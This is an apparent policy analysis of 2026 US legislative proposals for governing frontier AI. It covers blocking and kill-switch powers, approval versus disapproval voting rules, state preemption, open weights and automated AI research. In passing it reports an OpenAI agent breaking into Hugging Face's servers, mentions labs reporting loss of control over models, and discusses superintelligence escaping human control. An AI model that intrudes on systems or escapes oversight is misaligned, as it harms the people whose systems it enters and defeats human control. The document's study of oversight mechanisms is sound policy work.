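*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would leave less to officials' judgment about individual models. The proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set up rules and a process for reviewing models.

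| | Hawley-Blumenthal | FRONTIER Act | Sanders-Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | Congress; the energy secretary may propose changes | Congress; a commerce official may raise it | Congress, by defining superintelligence |
| Who clears a release? | Nobody, once the lab takes part in testing | Nobody | The new agency, through its review process |
| Who can stop a model? | Nobody, if the lab cooperates | The commerce secretary | Congress bans superintelligence; the agency enforces the ban |
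| On what finding? | The lab did not take part | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Broadly human-level ability, or the ability to disempower humanity |
| For how long? | Until the lab complies | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Permanently; other advanced AI until the agency has rules |
| Who reviews the decision? | Courts, under general law | The secretary, then federal courts | Courts, if the government prosecutes |

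Under the Sanders-Casar plan, Congress would make the central choice, but the agency would decide when the pause ended. A president who opposed the pause could appoint someone to issue weak rules within weeks, while one who supported it could let the agency take years.

Defining superintelligence is another problem. Hawley and Blumenthal, who only want the government to study superintelligence, require three features, including the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Sanders and Casar would ban any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", with up to 20 years in prison for violators and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. A prosecutor could argue that the best current models already meet that definition. Given the penalties, Congress would need to define the banned systems much more precisely.

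Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, have also proposed slowing AI with an immediate moratorium on new AI data centers. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents it as a way "to give democracy a chance to catch up". The moratorium would last until national safeguards ensured that AI was safe, that workers shared in the gains, and that data centers did not raise electricity prices or harm the environment. An agency could hardly deliver all of that under existing law, so in practice the moratorium would continue until Congress passed another statute. It would stop harmless data centers along with dangerous training runs, but labs could still train models in existing ones.

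The AI Kill Switch Act has a narrower purpose. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). That ability would be useful under any of the other plans, because an order to stop a model has little effect if the lab can't carry it out. The bill would also let the homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, order a slowdown or shutdown of a system "that can cause catastrophic harm".

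As the sponsors describe it, that trigger depends on what a system can do, regardless of how likely it is to do it, so almost any model that is very good at hacking might qualify. The bill would also conflict with the FRONTIER Act, which recognizes no other emergency power of this kind unless the law creating that power expressly refers to the Act. If Congress passed both without that reference, labs could reasonably be unsure whose orders they had to follow.

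### Where the bills stand

Senate leaders have been working on their own plan, which would create a duty of care requiring labs to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, Stan reports. If the government blocked a model, the lab could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. One option was to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a lab was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

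Under a duty of care, Congress would require reasonable steps, the lab would choose them, and a court might decide years later whether they were enough. A blocking power defined no more precisely would leave the government, like the lab, guessing what "unsafe" means until a court ruled.

By late September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill at the time (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

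Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, including one with the same main elements as the FRONTIER Act, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline for another bipartisan safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

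Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Their texts are therefore a better guide to the choices Congress faces than to what it will enact.

### What the labs propose

In a blueprint published in June 2026, OpenAI proposed leaving the pace of AI to democratic processes. The blueprint's main safeguard is a compulsory evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing institute. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a lab could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The number of models fully evaluated before release would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. If five labs each submitted a model and CAISI had time for only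 two, the other three labs could release theirs without a completed evaluation.

OpenAI would back up the evaluation with liability for severe harms, without a general exemption for labs that follow the rules. This gives labs a reason to listen to CAISI, since releasing a model after an official warning would look very bad in court. Liability doesn't solve the problem of a catastrophe that costs more than the lab is worth.

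Anthropic's proposed aviation-style framework goes further and would let the government block a deployment. But in October Politico published a draft bill that the company was circulating to lawmakers, and the draft disappointed many people who had expected Anthropic to ask for strict rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argues that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today, and that passing it could close off stronger legislation later. The worry about later legislation is reasonable whatever one thinks of the draft, because Congress rarely returns quickly to a subject it has just legislated on.

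In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a tougher plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training as well as releases. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Congress could vote on a fixed wait, unlike most judgments about individual models, but somebody would still have to decide when a model counts as "much stronger".

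David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is partly fair, because rich companies can afford assessments and delays more easily than new competitors can. But the waiting period would most affect whichever lab had the strongest model, which could well be Anthropic. Congress could limit the advantage established labs would gain by exempting smaller developers from the most expensive duties, as the FRONTIER Act does.

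### One model under three plans

Suppose a very large lab plans to launch a model on March 1. On February 19 testers discover that it can take over a hospital chain's computer network without help. The lab wants to launch anyway and add safeguards later.

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the lab can launch on schedule because it has met its obligations by joining the program and handing over its weights. The Energy Department sends the lab a report on the danger and may recommend containment measures. Congress could use the result to write a law, but it could not do so in ten days.

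OpenAI's blueprint also lets the launch go ahead. If CAISI made the discovery, the lab would be releasing the model against a recorded warning, which would later help an injured patient's lawyer. If CAISI's deadline had passed on February 18, the lab could have launched before anyone in government knew about the problem.

The FRONTIER Act could stop the launch. The IVO would have until February 22 to alert the commerce secretary. If the secretary gave the lab two days to fix the problem and issued a provisional order on February 24, the lab would have until March 6 to ask for a hearing. If it asked on the last day, the secretary would have until April 5 to decide. A final order issued that day would run until July 4, and the lab could go to court at once. Without a final order, the provisional one would expire by April 10.

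But the secretary might decide not to act. The test shows that the model can break into a network, while the bill, like the state laws, requires a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That risk is easy to imagine if the network belongs to hospitals. If the model could take over only the network of a chain of shoe shops, the secretary would find it harder to establish that risk, even if the lab had no good answer to the testers.

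### Vague triggers, politics and capture

The FRONTIER Act's trigger is looser than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of disaster. The disaster does not have to be near. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe within the next five years arguably presents a catastrophic risk today, if one in 1,000 is "material". This wording, like "significant risk" in Clause B (the imagined blocking power with a casualty and damage threshold), would very probably satisfy the Supreme Court's current nondelegation test, but it would still leave the secretary to decide how much risk is too much.

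A vague trigger also makes political misuse easier, since an administration could restrict a lab that had criticized it and call the order a safety measure. The sponsors' safeguards are procedural. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office stresses that each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and that the secretary must justify it at a hearing. These requirements improve on a private letter, but they protect a lab less well during the first 45 days, when the hearing takes place inside the department that issued the order.

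The bill's exception for constitutional claims may not help either. It covers claims that the emergency power or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional, not a lab's claim that officials used a valid power to punish its speech. Judges are reluctant to read a statute as shutting out constitutional claims altogether, so the lab might still get a hearing, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence.

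Capture is a bigger danger for the assessments than for the emergency orders, because the lab chooses its own IVO. The bill would require IVOs to show that they are independent of the industry, and the under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent. But the bill would shield licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the main penalty for a careless IVO would be losing its license, perhaps after a catastrophe had already happened.

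The think tank Third Way would instead give CAISI the deciding role. Its *Check Before Launch* argues that a government body could stop models with unacceptable risks and let the rest through. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that, with only about five frontier labs to cover, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private market built from scratch. That argument is persuasive if CAISI has enough staff. This approach also depends on one agency that a president can deprive of funding or pressure for a particular result.

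The FRONTIER Act makes the commerce secretary's emergency orders the only means of acting on imminent catastrophic risk. This protects labs from improvised orders, but it relies on one person. If the secretary ignores a warning, other federal officials cannot use older laws to address that risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation would rely less on emergency decisions. In its blueprint, a regulator writes standing safety standards, and the government uses emergency powers, subject to prompt court review, only when the standards cannot keep up with a threat.

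Obernolte and his cosponsors describe the bill as a compromise between safety and growth. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defends its tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That answers the complaint that the rules would crush startups. Critics who want labs to need permission before a release get only part of what they want. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls the bill "still a visibility bill at heart", though one with "a big stick attached".

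### Preemption: which legislature decides?

California, New York and Illinois have already made some of the choices that Congress is debating. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, would take those choices away from their legislatures. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping.

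The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, or incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and set rules for their own purchases, so California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI could probably continue. But the three barred subjects cover most of what the state frontier laws do.

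There is a good democratic argument for letting Congress decide. A frontier model reaches users in every state, and a rule California imposes on a lab can affect people in Ohio who had no vote on it. Labs also argue that following several sets of rules would be expensive. The three state laws are so similar that this cost is mostly hypothetical so far, but it would grow if other states passed stricter ones.

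The argument for the states is that their legislatures have actually voted. In a September letter organized with Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to set a federal minimum that states could exceed, and warned Congress against eliminating "strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

On most points the FRONTIER Act would not weaken what the three states now require. It would require a yearly audit, as Illinois does, and add the IVO assessments. Labs would also have to report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, while the state laws require a report only if someone was injured. Labs would therefore be much more likely to have to report an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports and could sue labs that broke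 the federal rules.

States would mainly lose the power to change their policies later. Suppose that in 2028 California's lawmakers decided that labs must have an outside body approve a model before releasing it. The FRONTIER Act would forbid that law. Preemption would move the decision to Congress only if Congress made it, and the Act doesn't create a federal approval requirement, leaving the decision to the lab.

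The three-year limit in the June draft would have forced Congress to revisit preemption or let states regulate again. The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower but has no end date. Read literally, the Act would stop states from requiring safety reports but still let them ban the release of models above a certain level of danger, because a ban that doesn't require reports or outside approval is neither a disclosure rule nor an audit rule. Labs would argue that Congress meant to preempt such bans too.

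## How can a legislature keep control when events move faster than it does?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and had stronger models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in use by mid-June. OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 between February and early July. At that rate, a leading lab replaces its best model every four or five months. Legislatures usually take much longer to pass a technology statute.

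| Law | Clock starts | Enacted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA authority over tobacco | Supreme Court ruling, March 2000 | June 2009 | 9 years |
| EU AI Act | Commission proposal, April 2021 | June 2024 | 38 months |
| US aircraft certification reform | Second 737 MAX crash, March 2019 | December 2020 | 21 months |
| California's SB 53 | Introduction, January 2025 | September 2025 | Almost 9 months |
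| US law forcing a sale or ban of TikTok | Introduction, March 2024 | April 2024 | 50 days |

A legislature doesn't need a new statute for each AI model, even though a lab could release about eight in the time the EU took to pass the AI Act. A law against releasing any model with a certain dangerous ability covers next year's models too. Speed matters more when someone has to stop a model within days, or when the tests named in a statute go out of date.

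Congress can hurry after a shock. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, says, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*). But laws passed in haste can be too open-ended. Three days after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed an authorization for military force with no end date, and presidents of both parties later used it against groups that did not exist in 2001.

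Deadlock is a bigger obstacle than procedure. In September, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slowdown, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, John Barrasso, told Roll Call that he saw no AI bill close to a vote. Democrats take over both houses in January, but they will still lack the votes to end a Senate filibuster or override a veto. Anderson (2026) makes this point in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, and it applies to AI bills too. Lack of expertise is another obstacle, since few members could interpret a biosecurity evaluation even if they had clearance to read it.

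Legislatures have long dealt with these problems by letting an official act first and deciding later whether to accept the result.

### Why Congress cannot simply cancel an order

For about fifty years, Congress could grant a power by statute and keep the right to cancel particular uses of it quickly, by a vote of one or both houses and without the president's approval. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this "legislative veto" in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

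In 1974 an immigration judge let Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, remain in the United States because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. The immigration statute allowed either house of Congress to overrule such decisions. In December 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five other people, without a debate or a recorded vote.

The Court ruled seven to two for Chadha. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House had made law, because it had changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress. The Constitution allows only one procedure for making law, "passage by a majority of both Houses and presentment to the President", as quoted in Ballotpedia's *Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) v. Chadha*. Two weeks later the Court applied the same rule to vetoes by both houses together.

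Justice Lewis Powell (1983), who agreed only with the result, wrote that the breadth of the ruling "gives one pause", since Congress had put the legislative veto in "literally hundreds" of statutes. Justice Byron White, dissenting, warned that Congress would now have to write impossibly detailed laws or surrender its lawmaking to the executive.

*Chadha*'s limit applied in June 2026, when both houses of Congress passed a resolution directing President Trump to withdraw US forces from hostilities with Iran, with the Senate voting 50 to 48. The resolution did not have the force of law, and a White House official said it had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).

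Congress can still build a vote into a statute in two ways. Under a disapproval rule, an official's act stands unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. The president will usually veto that resolution, so opponents need two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Under an approval rule, the act lapses on a fixed date unless Congress passes a joint resolution in its favor. Supporters need a majority in both houses, so opponents can end the act by blocking the resolution in either one. Both rules satisfy *Chadha*, because the president can sign or veto a joint resolution.

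### Disapproval in practice

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two houses of Congress end an emergency without the president. In 1985 Congress changed this to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto (notes to the U.S. Code). Opponents of an emergency now need a two-thirds majority to override a veto, a threshold Diamond (2026) calls "effectively insurmountable" in *One Emergency After Another*. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the southern border, and he vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of two-thirds.

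The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) counts 16 resolutions to end emergencies, one of which became law. That resolution ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden had planned to end it. The law also directs each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on every emergency. A Senate committee held two such reviews around 1980, and the Research Service found no public record of another until a member introduced a resolution in the 2005–2006 Congress.

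An expiry date does little to restrain an official who can extend it alone. Emergencies declared under the US National Emergencies Act expire after a year, but the president can renew them by publishing a notice. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists at least 89 emergencies, and more than 40 are still in force.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a fast-track procedure, free from the filibuster, for overturning an agency's new rule. In practice, it mainly helps a new president remove a predecessor's rules and does little to help Congress control the president in office. Ballotpedia (2025) reports that Congress had used it to overturn 42 rules by December 2025, 22 of them that year. All 42 resolutions passed in 2001, 2017–18, 2021 or 2025, soon after the White House changed parties. They struck down the previous administration's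 rules, so the new president was willing to sign them. In 2023 and 2024, members introduced more than 200 resolutions, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, and none became law. Biden vetoed 11.

The Congressional Review Act would not have worked against the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic either. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) explains that the Act covers rules, not orders in individual cases. E&E News' *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* describes how Republicans have stretched the word "rule" to cover older decisions that nobody had treated as rules before, but they did so with the administration's help.

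Arms sales have a similar record. The president must notify Congress of a large sale, usually 30 days ahead, and Congress has never stopped one with a joint resolution of disapproval. It came closest in 1986, when the Senate fell one vote short of overriding President Reagan's veto on missiles for Saudi Arabia. But the threat of defeat changed the deal, since Reagan had already dropped Stinger missiles from the package to win votes.

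Congress sometimes lets a decision take effect unless it votes to reject it, because it wants to keep members' local interests from blocking the decision. In the 1980s, most members agreed that the military had too many bases, but each defended the one at home. Under laws passed in 1988 and 1990, independent commissions drew up lists of closures, each of which Congress could reject only as a whole. Congress let all five lists through. On the last one, in 2005, the House voted 324 to 85 against stopping the closures. The same procedure could suit periodic updates to technical thresholds for AI, where members accept that someone must change the numbers but each might seek an exception for a local company.

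### When powers expire

Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 is a live example of an approval rule. A president may impose tariffs of up to 15 percent, but only for 150 days unless Congress passes a law extending them, as White & Case's *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff* (2026) explains. Trump turned to it after the Supreme Court struck down his emergency tariffs in February. Speaker Mike Johnson predicted "a challenge to find consensus" on an extension, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s ‘worldwide tariff’ sets stage for rebuke from Congress* reported. Congress did not extend the tariffs, and they lapsed on July 24, 2026, according to Shapiro's *What Is Section 122?*

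Unlike the emergencies act, the deadline let a divided Congress end the tariffs by doing nothing, when it could hardly have stopped them with a disapproval resolution. But the deadline limited only one of the powers available for pursuing the policy. Fortune (2026) reported shortly before the expiry that the president's trade team had promised to replace the lost revenue. An AI statute with an expiry date needs a clause that stops officials from reissuing the same restriction under another law.

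Congress also puts sunsets on whole programs, with mixed results. It let the ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004 and three surveillance powers from the Patriot Act lapse in 2020. It renewed Section 702, a program for intercepting foreigners' communications, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The ban and the three powers lapsed because supporters failed to assemble a majority in time, not because Congress voted to end them.

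Several bills would apply an approval rule to national emergencies. The National Emergencies Reform Act, introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, would end an emergency after 20 days of session unless Congress approved it. Reason's *Senators Rand Paul and Ron Wyden Pitch New Limitations* describes an earlier plan that allowed only 72 hours. Because only days in session count, the 20 days can stretch over two months if Congress goes home for August.

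The REINS Act (Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny) would go much further and require Congress to approve every major rule, usually one with a yearly economic effect of $100 million or more. A rule would fail without a joint resolution of approval within 70 session days. In an emergency, the president could put a rule into effect for 90 days without that approval. The House has passed versions of the bill several times since 2011, but it has never become law.

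Supporters argue that members would have to take a recorded position on the rules that matter most. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, suggested in 1984 that Congress could lawfully recover much of the legislative veto this way. But agencies issue dozens of major rules a year, and opponents could block any of them by controlling just one house. A federal rule requiring labs to install costly safeguards would almost certainly count as major. The bill rests on the assumption that a country is safer without a new rule than with one, which is reasonable for many regulations but much more doubtful for catastrophic risk. An approval rule is easier to defend for emergency orders, which officials issue rarely and with little outside scrutiny.

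### A 60-day order on a model

Suppose the commerce secretary orders a lab on March 1 to withdraw a model that can shut down hospital networks. Under the statute, the order expires after 60 days, on April 30, unless Congress passes a resolution approving it. The resolution has a fixed text that nobody can amend. Committees have 20 days to consider it, after which any member can bring it to the floor. The House must vote by day 40 and the Senate by day 50, with limited debate and no filibuster.

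The House approves the order 230 to 205, but the Senate rejects it 52 to 48. The order lapses, and the lab may relaunch the model on May 1.

Under a 60-day disapproval rule, the same votes would keep the model offline. The Senate would pass a resolution against the order and the House would defeat it. Even if 20 representatives then changed their minds, giving opponents 225 votes, the president could veto the resolution. Opponents would be 65 votes short of overriding the veto in the House and 15 short in the Senate, so the order would continue even though majorities in both houses opposed it.

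| What Congress does | Approval rule | Disapproval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both houses support the order | Order continues | Order continues |
| The houses disagree | Order lapses | Order continues |
| Majorities in both houses oppose it | Order lapses | Order continues after a veto |
| Two thirds of both houses oppose it | Order lapses | Order ends |
| Nobody holds a vote | Order lapses | Order continues |

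The guarantee of a vote is weaker than it looks, because the Constitution lets each house make its own rules. The National Emergencies Act gives committees 15 days and then calls for a floor vote within three, but the Congressional Research Service notes that nothing enforces these deadlines. In March 2025 the House avoided a vote on the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada by resolving that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days. On February 11, 2026, it voted to end the emergency by passing *H.J. Res. 72* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

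Under an approval rule, a president's allies gain less from avoiding a vote, because the order lapses without one. Leaders who oppose the order could still end it quietly by not holding a vote.

A 60-day rule is also slow for this industry. Commerce withdrew its restriction on Anthropic after 18 days, and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 lasted 12, so neither would have reached a vote. Short restrictions therefore need prompt court review and immediate notice to Congress. The statute should also prevent officials from issuing a new 60-day order on the same evidence.

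Voting on one lab's model is also a problem because legislatures are supposed to make general rules. The resolution could instead approve a standard, such as a temporary ban on deploying any model that can take over a hospital network without help, and leave the secretary to apply it. The standard would take longer to draft, but it would also cover a rival lab's model.

Neither rule helps if the secretary ignores a dangerous model, since there is no order to approve or reject. Congress would have to decide in advance that certain test results require action.

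### Which mistake is worse?

Under an approval rule, a deadlock in Congress puts the model back on the market even if it is dangerous, which could lead to a catastrophe. The members blocking approval of the restriction might not even believe the model is safe. They could be holding out for a concession on data centers or children's use of chatbots.

Under a disapproval rule, a restriction may outlast the reason for it. A president could keep a critic's best model offline for years, or lift the order in exchange for favors. The lab's customers would move to its competitors, which would then have a reason to lobby to keep the order in place. Given the record of national emergencies, this is the more predictable mistake. The FRONTIER Act's renewable 90-day orders carry some of the same risk, despite the bill's safeguards.

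The approval rule is the better choice for a model on a lab's own servers. If an order lapses when it should have stayed in force and new evidence of danger appears, the secretary can issue another within hours. The 60 days also give the lab time to repair its safeguards. This reasoning doesn't apply to an order that stops a lab from publishing weights, because the lab could publish them during a single day's lapse, and the release would be permanent.

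Congress could soften the deadline without giving the decision back to the president. For example, if the houses disagreed, the secretary could ask a federal judge for one 60-day extension but would have to prove that the danger remained. The model would stay offline during a close dispute, but no official could renew the order indefinitely. The judge would decide whether a danger exists, which suits a court better than deciding how fast AI should advance.

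### Where legislators could get their knowledge

A 60-day deadline is useful only if members can understand the evidence by then. From the early 1970s until 1995, Congress had its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. The office explained technologies and compared policies but usually did not recommend one. In 1983, it found little evidence to support screening employees with lie detectors. Congress banned most private employers from this practice in 1988.

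The new Republican majority stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 as part of its budget cuts. Critics had also complained that the office's reports took too long, often more than a year. Its final budget was about $22 million, less than a quarter of the $100 million training-cost threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive it through an ordinary spending bill.

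The Government Accountability Office has had a science and technology team since 2019, and it could take on some of this work. But a larger team or a revived assessment office would need continuing access to models before an emergency begins, which the old office lacked. Staff who had never seen a lab's internal tests could hardly judge a 60-day order by day 40. Congress could require labs to give cleared staff the same test results they give the Commerce Department, and ask the staff for a short memo within two weeks instead of a book-length study.

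The evidence may also be too sensitive to share with all 535 members of Congress. Congress dealt with this in 1946 by creating the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the members built up expertise. They also became some of the nuclear industry's strongest supporters, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977. An AI committee would face the same temptation, especially if most of its technical advice came from the labs. Limiting how long members serve on it would reduce that danger, but they would leave just as they had learned the subject.

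## Who should decide on open weights, automated AI research and AI in government?

Product approval depends on an official being able to check a product before anyone sells it and withdraw it later. Some AI decisions don't fit that pattern. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can withdraw them. A lab can use a model to build a stronger one without selling anything. And safety tests can't settle whether a government should let AI make government decisions.

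### Open weights

Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026, and did not need government approval to do so. Whether Congress should have a say in such releases depends partly on how soon someone abroad would publish a similar model anyway.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the day a public closed model first reached the same benchmark score. On December 3 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found that the lag has averaged four months since January.

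The gap in hacking ability seems to be longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, also called Zhipu. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model builds complete software attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

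If these gaps persist, a US ban on publishing a frontier model would give defenders roughly three to seven more months. That is long enough to fix many software flaws but too short to prepare for an engineered virus, since developing and distributing vaccines can take years.

The same figures weaken the case for blocking Ergo. Kimi scored higher and its weights had been public for four weeks, so a ban would have left people free to download a more capable Chinese model. The fact that a release can't be undone matters most when a model can do something dangerous that no published model can. Congress could limit a ban to such models, although one reckless release abroad would then allow every American lab to release a model with the same dangerous capability.

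In July Microsoft organized a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which 235 companies signed, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The companies argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models cheaply, keep a few labs from controlling the technology, and let outsiders find flaws. They concede that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but say defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. For example, after OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weights model on its own systems, according to the Atlantic Council. Just Security adds that ending American open releases would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models.

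Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic that he opposes a ban but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many signatories build on open ones.

Amodei has the better argument on safety. The letter relies on the record of open-source software, where a maintainer can fix a flaw and users can install the update. But a lab can't update copies of a model that other people hold, and volunteers can't patch a model's skill at designing viruses as they would a bug. This supports testing models before publication, but not banning open weights as a category. Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban and objects to exempting open models from rules on risk.

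### What a national legislature can still decide

On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open models. The chairs compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later spent $5 billion replacing it. The House Homeland Security Committee expects models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committee also reports that anyone can remove a published model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

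*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations from the chairs, including an American open-weights program, an inventory of the AI inside products, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These measures could reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but they would do little about misuse, since hackers don't rely on federal contracts.

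The administration considered going further on its own. Just Security lists a national emergency declaration among the options officials discussed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that by November officials were weighing a milder plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Under that plan, Airbnb would have to state on its website that its customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen.

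The scope of a ban would be difficult to define. The Atlantic Council asks whether it would cover a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a version hosted in Europe. The answers would determine which American businesses had to rebuild their products, which is a good reason for Congress to define the scope instead of leaving it to an emergency order.

Congress can decide whether American labs may publish their models, whether American cloud companies may host foreign ones, and where government agencies may use them. It cannot stop a lab in Beijing from publishing a model, but it can restrict chip exports, which affect what foreign labs can train. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can work only at chokepoints like these, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

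Anything more needs China's cooperation. That may be possible, since Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). Amodei also thinks self-interest might lead China to cooperate on testing for biological weapons.

Legislatures have the strongest case for voting in advance on whether American labs may publish model weights, because nobody can undo publication. The possibility that weights are protected speech is another reason to legislate. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would still build speech protections into any licensing system. A statute can provide protections such as a published standard and a deadline more securely than an agency improvising under export law.

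Congress could vote once on which dangerous abilities rule out publishing a model's weights, and let an agency test whether a particular model has them.

### Automated AI research

A rule that applies at release does not cover a model that a lab keeps for its own engineers. Willison notes that by August, Anthropic was producing 80 percent of its code with Claude Code, and OpenAI had used its Sol model to cut the cost of running its systems by 20 percent. If such work speeds up the development of the next model, and that model speeds up the one after it, new models could arrive faster than the people responsible for checking them can keep up.

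On July 28 employees of the leading labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives also signed, and Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down now, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This makes the letter easier to sign, so the signatures are weak evidence of how many signatories would support a pause.

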